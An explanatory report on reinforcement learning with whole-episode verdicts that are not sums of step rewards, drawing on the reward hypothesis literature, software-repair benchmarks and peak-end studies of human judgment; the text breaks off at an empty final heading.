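# Whole-episode verdicts that are not a sum of step rewards

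## What does it mean that a verdict is not a sum of step rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its present situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one complete run from start to finish is an episode, or trajectory. An episode of H steps leaves the record

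τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H),

where s_h is the state at step h and a_h the action. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. How the agent got there makes no difference.

The agent's goal is expressed through step rewards, which are numbers assigned to individual steps. A step reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action. The sum of the step rewards over an episode is the return, and a policy's value is its expected return, or the average over chance outcomes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's task as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many treatments also use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, but episodes of a known length don't need one.

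With ten actions to choose from and twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions, too many to try. The Bellman recursion avoids trying them all by working backwards. At the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the largest reward, and that reward is the state's value. One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, and those values are already known. Repeating this back to the first step gives a value for each state at each step. In every state, the agent then takes the action that is worth most.

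When a verdict is a sum of step rewards, an agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected. An agent with 7 points so far and an agent with 2, in the same state, face the same choice, because adding 7 or 2 to every option does not change which option is largest. The policy therefore needs no memory. The average of "reward now plus rewards later" also equals the reward now plus the average of the rewards later, so one number per state can summarize the whole uncertain future.

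Backward planning also works for some criteria that are not sums, but not for all of them. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives Bellman equations for rules that combine rewards one at a time, including the discounted sum and a discounted maximum. When the environment involves chance, the condition on averaging is harder to meet. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that it holds in general only if the combined value is a constant plus a multiple of the value of what comes later, which is true of multiplying rewards but not of taking their minimum. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-step problem in which an agent must remember its earlier reward to achieve the highest expected minimum.

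### One repair, five verdicts

Suppose now that nobody supplies step rewards. An overseer reads the finished episode and gives a single judgment on it, either pass/fail or a number. That judgment is the verdict, y or R(τ). A verdict is additive if some Markov step reward r satisfies

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

for every possible episode. It is holistic if no such r exists for the states and actions at hand. This gives an easy check. Under an additive verdict, swapping one last action for another in a given state changes the verdict by the same amount whatever came before.

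Suppose an agent has four steps to repair a fault that runs through four modules and makes a program print wrong dates. At each step, one module comes up, and the agent edits the code, writes a test, opens some other file or does nothing. The state consists of the module on the screen and the step number, with no log of earlier actions. After the fourth step, a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the program, gives a verdict on the whole repair. The table lists five standards the maintainer might apply. For each standard, it shows what the same last step adds to the verdict, compared with doing nothing, after two different histories.

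| The maintainer's standard | Last step | Adds after one history | Adds after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if all four edits are correct | A correct edit | 1, if the first three were correct | 0, if one of them was wrong |
| Pass if at least three edits are correct | A correct edit | 1, if two of the first three were correct | 0, if all three were |
| Pass only if a test came before the first edit | The first edit | 1, if the agent had written a test | 0, if it had not |
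| Each further test of the same function earns half as much | A test | 4 points, if it is the first | 1 point, if it is the third |
| One point per correct edit, but nothing at all if the agent opened the customers' password file | A correct edit | 1 point, if the file stayed closed | 0, if the agent opened it |

The two entries differ in every row, so all five verdicts are holistic.

The first is an all-success verdict, which multiplies four outcomes, each 0 or 1. The function that combines the step quantities into a verdict is the aggregation rule, σ, which in this row is the product. SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests coding agents on real software faults, combines test results in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has some tests that fail until the fault is fixed and regression tests that check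 whether unrelated functions still work. A code change counts only if it passes all of them, so an agent that repairs the dates but breaks the login page gets no credit.

Under the threshold standard, the maintainer adds up the correct edits and then checks whether the total reaches the threshold, so the verdict is not itself a sum. A fourth correct edit doesn't change the verdict for an agent that already has three, and neither does a single correct edit for an agent that has spoiled the other modules.

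A verdict that depends on the order of actions may not be a sum of step rewards, even if those rewards can vary with the step number, for example by rewarding a test early and an edit late. In a two-step task where only "test, then edit" passes, "test, edit" scores 1, while "edit, test", "test, test" and "edit, edit" all score 0. The first two episodes together contain a test and an edit at each step, and so do the last two. If the verdict were a sum of step rewards, both pairs would therefore have the same total score, but the first pair totals 1 and the second totals 0.

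A holistic verdict can be graded rather than pass/fail, as with the declining credit for tests. The password-file rule also differs from the all-success standard because the agent can botch three edits and still keep its point for the fourth, but it loses all its points if it opens the password file.

Whether a verdict is holistic depends on both the verdict and what the state contains. If the state held the program's entire code, the first maintainer's verdict would depend only on the last state and action. A step reward of 0 until the end, and then 1 for a correct program, would reproduce it. Adding the code to the state would not turn the verdicts on order and on the password file into sums of step rewards, because two episodes can end with identical code even if in one of them the agent wrote the test too late or read the passwords.

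Murphy makes a related point about the video game Minecraft, where a single state or change of state may not show whether the agent has met a goal such as shearing a sheep for wool. He concludes more generally that reward functions will need to depend on more than the current step. This is in tension with the "reward hypothesis", an influential claim that every goal amounts to maximizing an expected sum of rewards. Murphy writes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

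### Three situations that look alike

Three different situations can look much the same in an experiment's records, because each may leave only a single judgment at the end of an episode. Ren and Xie analyse a version of each situation.

**(a) A true sum exists, and the overseer reveals only the total.** Each edit has its own worth, and the maintainer cares about the sum of those worths, but the agent receives only that sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies this setting. The agent lacks information about what each edit is worth, but it can work this out with enough varied episodes. For example, if edits A and B together score 5, and A alone scores 3, then B is worth 2. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes the existence of such a sum, at least approximately, as a common assumption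 in work on end-of-episode rewards. The assumption is attractive because, with no structure at all, an agent might in the worst case have to go through every possible episode, and the number of possible episodes grows exponentially with length.

How often feedback arrives is a separate question from whether it is a sum of step rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each episode into segments and gives the agent one signal per segment, a middle ground between a reward at every step and a single score at the end. When that signal is the sum of the segment's rewards, the agent is still in situation (a), but with more detailed feedback than a single final score.

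**(b) A true sum exists, but the agent gets only noisy yes-or-no feedback about it.** In Ren and Xie's version, an overseer compares two finished episodes and says which is better. The larger the gap between their hidden totals, the more likely the overseer is to pick the episode with the higher one. These answers give less information than the totals would, but they are still evidence about a sum, and the agent's task is still to make that sum large. Ren and Xie therefore use the same learning algorithm for both cases and change only the part that fits step rewards to the feedback.

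**(c) The verdict is itself the goal, and it is not a sum.** The maintainer wants a repair that passes, and the pass is not a proxy for some hidden total. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) study this kind of problem in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, where the agent receives a 1 or a 0 after each episode and aims to collect as many 1s as it can. They assume a logistic model, in which a latent score for the episode determines the probability of a pass, but they do not assume that a Markov reward underlies the verdict.

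Situations (b) and (c) are the hardest to tell apart because the agent may receive exactly the same string of yeses and noes in both, even though it should act differently. Suppose the maintainer awards points for edits and passes a repair that reaches 3 points. At the last module, the agent can make a cautious edit, which earns 1 point for certain, or attempt a bold rewrite, which earns 3 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The rewrite earns 1.2 points on average. If the points are the goal and the pass is only evidence of them, the agent should always attempt the rewrite. If the pass is the goal, the best choice for the same module depends on how many points the agent already has. With 2 points, it should make the cautious edit and pass for certain, while with 0 or 1 it can pass only by attempting the rewrite.

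The best policy for getting a pass is therefore history-dependent, meaning it uses what happened earlier in the episode as well as the current state. Chatterji and colleagues stress that this can happen under their model even when the latent score is a sum over steps, because the probability of a pass is a curved function of that score.

The rest of this report is about situation (c). The other two appear only for contrast, although many methods designed for them are used when the situation is actually (c).

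### Why experts judge finished episodes

The problem arises in overseeing AI systems because expert attention is scarce. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) called this problem scalable oversight and proposed a very simple first experiment. An agent receives its reward on only a random 10% of episodes, in a task such as balancing a pole on a cart, to test whether it still learns nearly as fast. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation among the practical challenges that make scalable oversight necessary.

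Scoring every step would quickly use up an expert's time. Efroni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where a person asked to score every moment of every drive may refuse or take too long to be useful. They also suspect that users who are repeatedly asked about an interface will lose patience and rate it lower because of the questions. A finished episode is often easier to judge. Chatterji and colleagues observe that when a robot folds laundry, there is no obvious reward for each movement, but checking the folded pile is fairly easy. The judgment can also have more than two levels, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), where a person gives each finished episode one of several grades.

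Scarcity explains why the expert gives one judgment per episode, but that judgment could still be a sum, since a maintainer could in principle score each edit and report the total. Whether the judgment is holistic depends on the standard the expert applies, and software review gives some idea of such standards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from models released in 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's automated tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. The reasons they could choose for a rejection included damage to other code, which is grounds for refusing a patch even if it fixes the original fault. An all-success standard would work the same way, though METR did not set out to test for one.

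Such reviewers are still needed even when there are automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. It calls holistic grading by trained reviewers resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

Expert verdicts are noisy too. METR also gave its maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, without saying who had written which patches. The maintainers accepted 68% of them and rated them, on average, about 90% of the way to being fit to merge. This noise does not turn situation (c) into situation (b). An agent can still maximize the probability that a maintainer accepts its repairs, and that probability, like a noiseless verdict, need not be a sum over the agent's steps.

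## When can a verdict be rewritten as a sum over steps?

Every verdict can be written as a sum of step rewards if the state at each step contains the whole record of the episode so far. The last state and action then contain the entire episode, so a designer can set the reward to R(τ) at the last step and to zero at every earlier step. This reward is Markov with respect to the expanded state.

A designer can also spread the verdict over the episode. Fix a policy, let v(h) be the average verdict among episodes that share the same first h steps, and at step h pay the change in the expected verdict, v(h) − v(h−1). The total is

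[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(H) − v(H−1)]

= v(H) − v(0) = R(τ) − v(0).

The sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel, leaving v(H) − v(0). Nothing is uncertain after the last step, so v(H) is the verdict, R(τ). The starting value v(0) is the same for every episode, and adding it to the first reward makes the total exactly R(τ).

Suppose the maintainer passes a repair only if all four edits are correct, and an agent gets each edit right half the time. The chance of a pass starts at 1/16 and doubles with each correct edit. If the reward for each edit is the change in that chance, four correct edits receive 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. If the first two edits are correct and the third is wrong, the third receives −1/4 and the fourth receives 0 either way. The rewards total 15/16 in the first case and −1/16 in the second, which are the verdicts 1 and 0 minus the starting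 chance of 1/16. Because the reward for a correct fourth edit depends on the earlier edits, the reward is Markov only if the state records whether they were all correct.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) use the same identity in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, setting the reward for each step to the worth of the history after the step minus its worth before. They warn that a bounded agent may be unable to compute this reward, because in general it requires complete memory of the past. In the repair example, suppose each step has five possible outcomes (a correct edit, a wrong edit, a test, another file or nothing) and the modules come up in a fixed order. The agent can then face 4 different states if the state contains only the module and the step number, but 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 if it contains the full history. For a twenty-step repair, the figures are 20 and about 24 trillion,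 and a learner using the full history would almost never see the same late state twice.

### A test for two steps

Suppose an episode has two steps, each of which either succeeds (1) or fails (0), and the second state has no record of how the first step went. The verdict R(x₁, x₂) has four values, and it is additive exactly when

R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0) = 0.

A verdict R(x₁, x₂) on two steps, where each xᵢ is 0 or 1, can be written as a sum r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) exactly when R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0) = 0. If the verdict is such a sum, each reward appears in this expression once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is 0. Conversely, suppose the equation holds, and define r₁(x₁) = R(x₁, 0) and r₂(x₂) = R(0, x₂) − R(0, 0). These rewards add up to the verdict at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) for any R, and the equation ensures that they also do at (1,1).

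The left-hand side is the interaction between the steps. It measures how much more a success at the second step adds when the first step succeeded than when it failed.

| Verdict | R(0,0) | R(0,1) | R(1,0) | R(1,1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two steps agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| At least one succeeds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
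| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A verdict that requires two steps to have the same outcome is further from a sum of step rewards than one that requires both steps to succeed. If both must succeed, success at the second step sometimes helps and never hurts. If the outcomes must match, success at the second step helps after a first success but hurts after a first failure, so no reward for the second step alone can have the right sign in both cases.

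The test also covers an overseer who counts successes but values each additional success less than the one before. If f(n) is the verdict on n successes, the interaction is f(2) − 2f(1) + f(0), which is 0 only if the second success adds as much as the first. If f is the square root, the interaction is about −0.59.

For longer episodes, a verdict is additive only if the interaction is 0 for every pair of steps and every way of filling in the others. In the four-edit repair, the last two edits have an interaction of 1 if the first two were correct, but 0 if either was wrong. Someone who tested the last two edits only when an earlier one was wrong would wrongly conclude that the maintainer adds up edits. A verdict on H pass/fail steps can assign a different value to each of the 2^H combinations, while an additive verdict has only H + 1 free numbers (a constant, plus a value for success at each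 step). Additivity therefore imposes 2^H − H − 1 separate conditions, which is 11 for four steps and more than a million for twenty, and a single clear interaction is enough to refute it.

### Independence between steps

The interaction test needs numerical verdicts. Economists studied a harder version of the problem, in which a person says only which of two bundles of goods she prefers, and asked whether any additive score reproduces her ranking. Gérard Debreu proved the classical theorem in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960), and Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) gives a slightly more general form. The theorem's main condition is coordinate independence. For episodes, this means that if two episodes share a step, replacing it in both with the same new step must not change which episode the judge prefers.

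Suppose at least three steps matter and each step's quantity can vary without gaps, as the time spent on a step can. If a judge ranks all episodes consistently and without sudden jumps, the ranking can be represented by a continuous additive score if and only if it satisfies coordinate independence. When only two steps matter, the ranking must also satisfy the Thomsen condition, under which (a, v) ties with (c, s) whenever (a, t) ties with (b, s) and (b, v) ties with (c, t). Any additive score requires this condition. If each letter stands for its step's score, the two ties give a + t = b + s and b + v = c + t, and adding these equations and cancelling b and t leaves a + v = c + s.

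A holistic judge typically violates coordinate independence. Suppose two repairs differ only in whether the first edit is correct. If the three edits they share are all correct, the all-success maintainer prefers the repair with the correct first edit. If any shared edit is wrong, both repairs fail and the maintainer has no preference. Under the verdict "the two steps agree", the preference about the first step reverses when the second step changes. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, on the HET Website, calls the matching condition for choices over time non-complementarity between periods.

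The theorem does not cover steps that only pass or fail, because they do not vary continuously, and many overseers judge steps this way. Wakker notes that for finite sets of outcomes, the necessary and sufficient conditions form an infinite sequence of axioms with no straightforward way to test them. The task is much easier with numbers than with only a ranking.

A ranking can be additive even when the verdict is not. Suppose a judge gives each of two steps a quality of 1 or 2 and multiplies them, so the possible verdicts are 1, 2, 2 and 4. The interaction is 1, so the verdict is not additive, but its base-2 logarithms 0, 1, 1 and 2 are additive and rank the episodes identically. The logarithms can replace the verdict if the agent fully controls the outcome. Under uncertainty, they may not be an adequate replacement. An even gamble between verdicts of 1 and 4 averages 2.5, which is better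 than a certain 2, but the average logarithm is 1 in both cases. Taking logarithms can't make the all-success verdict on pass/fail steps additive, even without uncertainty, because its ranking violates independence.

Koopmans treated sequences over time in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960). Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, build a cleaner version on his two intuitive conditions. Initial-tradeoff independence means that how a person trades today against tomorrow does not depend on what comes later. Stationarity means that if two sequences start with the same item, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference unchanged. Together with some technical conditions, such as continuity and a limit on how much the remote future matters, these give the score

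u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

with ρ between 0 and 1. Debreu's theorem allows a different scoring function for each step, while here one function serves for all of them. Koopmans had never specified which sequences his preferences covered, and his axioms unintentionally ruled out unbounded utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues repair both faults.

The all-success maintainer also violates stationarity, because all continuations tie after a shared wrong edit, even if one would have been better without that edit. Economists often respond to such violations with hyperbolic discounting, which changes the weight of each period, but that does not help here because the score is still a sum.

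### The reward hypothesis, premise by premise

The reward hypothesis is true if the goal is to follow a particular policy that needs no memory. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out, a reward of +1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other is enough. But a designer who can write down that reward already knows the right action in every state.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three richer kinds of task, in which a designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward expresses the task if the returns it produces match the specification. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, for example, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every other policy must do worse. They prove that each kind includes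 tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One counterexample works for all three. The agent passes through two states and can take action a or b in each, and the designer accepts only behavior that uses both actions. This is the "exactly one succeeds" verdict from the table. Preferring "a, then b" to "a, then a" requires a higher reward for b than for a in the second state, but preferring "b, then a" to "b, then b" requires a higher reward for a in that same state. A more everyday example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

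Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward exists for a given task in a known, finite environment, and finds one if it does. It treats the reward for each state and action as an unknown and solves the resulting linear inequalities in polynomial time. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as though every finite environment had an inexpressible task. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works. The random trials are better evidence that the problem is common.

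In a second counterexample, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another, though the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a goal, because the two policies produce identical episodes. An overseer who judges episodes could not tell them apart.

Bowling and colleagues start instead from preferences over lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible history some probability. They use four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

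- Completeness: the judge can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

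Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each history can be assigned a number such that ranking options by their average number reproduces the preferences. An overseer who scores every episode and wants the highest average score satisfies all four axioms, since the score is that number. The score can also be written as a telescoping sum of step rewards that depend on the history.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Its simplest form requires a judge facing an even chance of two histories to be indifferent about which one has a given extra step added at the start. The corresponding test for two pass/fail steps compares two coin flips. The first gives "both succeed" or "both fail", and the second gives "only the first succeeds" or "only the second succeeds". Each step succeeds half the time under either coin, so an additive judge is indifferent between them.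 If the verdict requires both steps to succeed, the average is 1/2 for the first coin and 0 for the second. If it requires the steps to agree, the averages are 1 and 0. The difference between the two averages is always half the interaction between the steps.

The full axiom is more permissive than this. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the worth u of a step t followed by a history h is

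u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where the multiplier γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. This form includes the all-success verdict. Give a successful step a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1, and a failed step a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 0. A perfect episode then totals 0 and any other totals −1, which is the verdict minus 1. In effect, counting stops at the first failure. The verdict is still not a plain sum, which according to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* requires a further additivity axiom.

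A multiplier does not help when the steps must agree, because a second step that improves the verdict after a success worsens it after a failure. It also does not help when a pass requires three correct edits out of four. After a correct first edit, two more correct edits are enough to pass, but after a wrong one they are no better than none, so the multiplier for a wrong edit would have to be 0. Nothing after a wrong edit could then affect the verdict, yet three correct edits after a wrong first one still earn a pass.

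Critics have challenged the other axioms too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that completeness excludes goals whose outcomes nobody can compare. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, since a person may be unable to rank one against the other and still not be indifferent between them. The objection applies to a maintainer who refuses to put two repairs on one scale. Once the maintainer has scored both on that scale, the ranking is complete, whether or not the repairs should have been compared.

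Independence fails when the overseer limits an average. Suppose the overseer wants as many correct edits as possible from a policy that opens the password file in at most 10% of episodes. Policy A averages two correct edits and never opens the file. Policy B averages three but opens it in 15% of episodes, so the overseer prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip before each episode determines whether the agent follows its policy or does nothing. B then opens the file in only 7.5% of episodes and averages 1.5 correct edits to A's 1, so the overseer prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate both independence and continuity. A longer memory does not help, because the limit applies to the policy's average over many episodes and cannot be written as a verdict on a single episode.

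Attitudes to risk can break different axioms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of someone who prefers a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This is often modeled as maximizing the average of f(total), where f rises more and more slowly. They prove that if two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions identically, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, then one return is a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. No new Markov reward can therefore have this f(total) as its return. Independence still holds, however, and adding the running total to the state solves the problem. The reward at each step can then be f(new total) − f(old total), which telescopes.

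A penalty on variance is harder to rewrite as a sum over steps. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose its score is the mean total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total exactly 1 every time and scores 1, but the agent has to remember what it received. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the temporal axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. This recovers the best policy, but the penalty also violates independence. A certain 1 ranks above a certain 0, so independence requires a coin flip between them to rank above the certain 0 too. The coin flip scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and ranks below it, so adding memory cannot turn the whole ranking into a ranking by expected reward.

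Several objectives can sometimes be combined into one reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), which is otherwise critical of the hypothesis, accepts that a fixed rule can merge several drives into one number and that the state can include weights that vary with context. But Skalse and Abate prove that, without changing the state, one Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several expected returns only if the ranking is equivalent to ranking by a fixed weighted sum of those returns. This excludes ranking policies by their worst average, or by a first objective with a second as tie-breaker. For example, if an agent only writes tests in half of its episodes and only edits in the other half, its average on each task is half that of a specialist in that task, but every episode scores zero on one of the two. An overseer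 who judged each episode by its lower score would therefore give every episode zero. Several Markov rewards used together can express more than one can, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, which concern what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can produce the right ranking of policies, for instance by penalizing every state from which the agent can't return. No single reward does this in all environments, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. Choosing the right reward requires knowledge of the environment, which remembering more of the episode doesn't supply.

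### What a richer state costs

When the overseer's goal is the expected verdict on finished episodes, only the temporal axiom can fail, and adding enough of the history to the state always restores it. The number of states needed depends on how much history must be recorded. If the two steps must agree, one bit recording the first result is enough. In the twenty-step repair, a flag for "no mistake so far" gives 39 states instead of the 24 trillion histories, and a count of correct edits gives 210. If each edit can receive a different fractional score, the running total may take almost as many values as there are histories.

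*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) gives the general construction. A monitor with finitely many states tracks the episode, and each new state pairs the monitor's state with the environment's. The reward is Markov on these pairs, and an optimal policy needs no other memory. Ten monitor states and a thousand environment states make up to ten thousand pairs. Reward machines apply the same idea. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as keeping just enough memory to make a reward Markov again.

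The agent must also be able to see the enlarged state. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent and sends it the reward. If the agent's own state omits the flag, the agent may receive a reward of 1 for an edit in one episode and 0 for the same edit in the next, and nothing it can observe would explain the difference.

Skalse and Abate object to relying on the environment's states to record the history. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state reveals the history, and a Markov reward can produce a return equal to any function of the original return. But building that reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would not induce the same behavior in a different environment. Abel and colleagues similarly worry that rewards based on histories may not be reasonable to learn because there are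 so many histories.

If we can enlarge the state at will, the reward hypothesis holds for every verdict on finished episodes, but this doesn't tell us whether an agent could learn from the resulting rewards. If the state is fixed, the hypothesis is false even for verdicts as simple as "the two steps agree". Other ways of writing down goals each have their own gaps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies that linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express and Markov rewards cannot, and another ranking for which the reverse is true.

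The choice of state matters when a reward is learned from people's judgments. Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markov reward to their data. That model is correct only if the people who gave the judgments were adding up step rewards that depend on the states the algorithm uses.

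## Do human and AI judges add up the steps when they judge a whole episode?

Psychologists have run experiments on this question since the early 1990s, mostly with pain and discomfort. In the simplest model, which Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call summation over time, the badness of an experience is the sum of the badness of its moments. This implies what they call temporal monotonicity, meaning that adding a moment of misery can only make the whole experience worse.

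In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested the adding-up rule on 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but the hand stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most students found less painful but still unpleasant. When the students later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 did.

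Write d₁, d₂, … for the discomfort in each second. The totals are

short trial: d₁ + … + d₆₀

long trial: d₁ + … + d₆₀ + d₆₁ + … + d₉₀.

The first 60 seconds were equally bad in both trials. At the end of that minute, the students' average ratings were 8.44 and 8.34 on a scale from 0 to 14. The long trial's total discomfort is therefore higher by d₆₁ + … + d₉₀, the discomfort of its last 30 seconds. If those seconds hurt at all, this sum is positive, and anyone who adds up discomfort must prefer the short trial.

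A sum could still explain the choice if each second in the warmer water counted as a small gain. But Kahneman and colleagues doubt that students who chose the long trial would have kept their hand in the water if someone had offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds.

An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, described in the same paper, suggests that people instead judge an episode mainly by its worst and last moments, a pattern called the peak-end rule. Subjects saw another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the whole episode. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less bad than 2-5-8, although the only difference was five more minutes of discomfort. A combination of the worst and last ratings accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and the length of the episode explained only another 3%.

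In its simplest form, the peak-end rule averages the worst and last ratings. Adding a 4 to the series 2-5-8 lowers its overall badness from 8 to 6, but adding a 4 to 2-2-2 raises it from 2 to 4. The effect of the added step depends on the steps before it, so a judge who follows the rule gives holistic verdicts.

### Length, endings and peaks

Neglect of duration conflicts with a sum only when episodes differ in length. If every episode has H steps, the average is the sum divided by H, so averaging ranks episodes in the same order as adding. If the state includes the step number, a sum can also weight the ending more heavily by giving the last step a larger reward. The peak does not fit a sum in this way, because which moment is the worst depends on all the others. Raising one rating from 2 to 4 changes the peak if the rest are 2, but not if one of them is 8.

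The largest clinical experiment, *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes. The extra time was less painful than a usual ending. Patients in the extended group rated their final pain at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary group, and later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

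But the extended examinations lasted only about a minute longer on average, and their average pain was slightly lower. Average pain multiplied by average duration was about 97 for the extended group and 99 for the ordinary one. The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of a procedure, but unlike the cold-water experiment, it doesn't show that people prefer more total pain. Patients' ratings of total discomfort also correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10).

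*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, found similar results. The peak-end measure had a correlation of 0.58 with people's overall judgments, and duration had almost no effect. The plain average predicted the judgments about as well as the peak-end measure did.

An experience with a high peak usually has a high average too, so researchers need to check whether the peak helps predict the overall judgment beyond what the average predicts. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,889 people who reported their well-being several times a day for four weeks. Peaks and endings influenced the later judgments beyond the average, but the size of the effect depended on how the question was worded. *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness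 on symptom recall and anticipation*, a randomized trial of breathlessness during exercise, found that the worst moment predicted what people recalled and that the ending did not improve the prediction.

Other results look more like adding. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people that failed to reproduce the peak-end rule for small pleasures such as gifts. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* summarizes research on whole days, in which the duration-weighted average was the best predictor and people largely ignored endings.

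Even if the peak affects people's verdicts beyond its effect on the average, they may still be adding something other than the raw ratings. If a judge adds the squares of the ratings, for example, the series 5-5-5 and 2-5-8 total 75 and 93, so the one with the higher peak comes out worse even though their averages are the same. To rule out every sum, an experimenter has to test whether the effect of changing one moment depends on the others. The comparison of 2-5-8 with 2-5-8-4 comes close to such a test, but most of the evidence is correlational.

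It is unclear how much the tendency to judge an episode by its worst and final moments, and not by its length, carries over to judging an agent's work. People show it even when the pain isn't their own, as doctors and nurses did when judging patients' discomfort in an earlier colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe. Forgetting isn't the main cause either. Most of the students in the cold-water experiment could tell which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge, so a maintainer with a complete log of a repair could make the same mistake.

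The standard of correctness is different for pain and for edits, though. Each second of pain is bad in itself, so a sum is a natural benchmark, and a verdict that departs from it is suspect. An edit may be worth nothing unless the other edits are also right, so judging the edits correctly may require not adding up their separate values.

### When people judge agents

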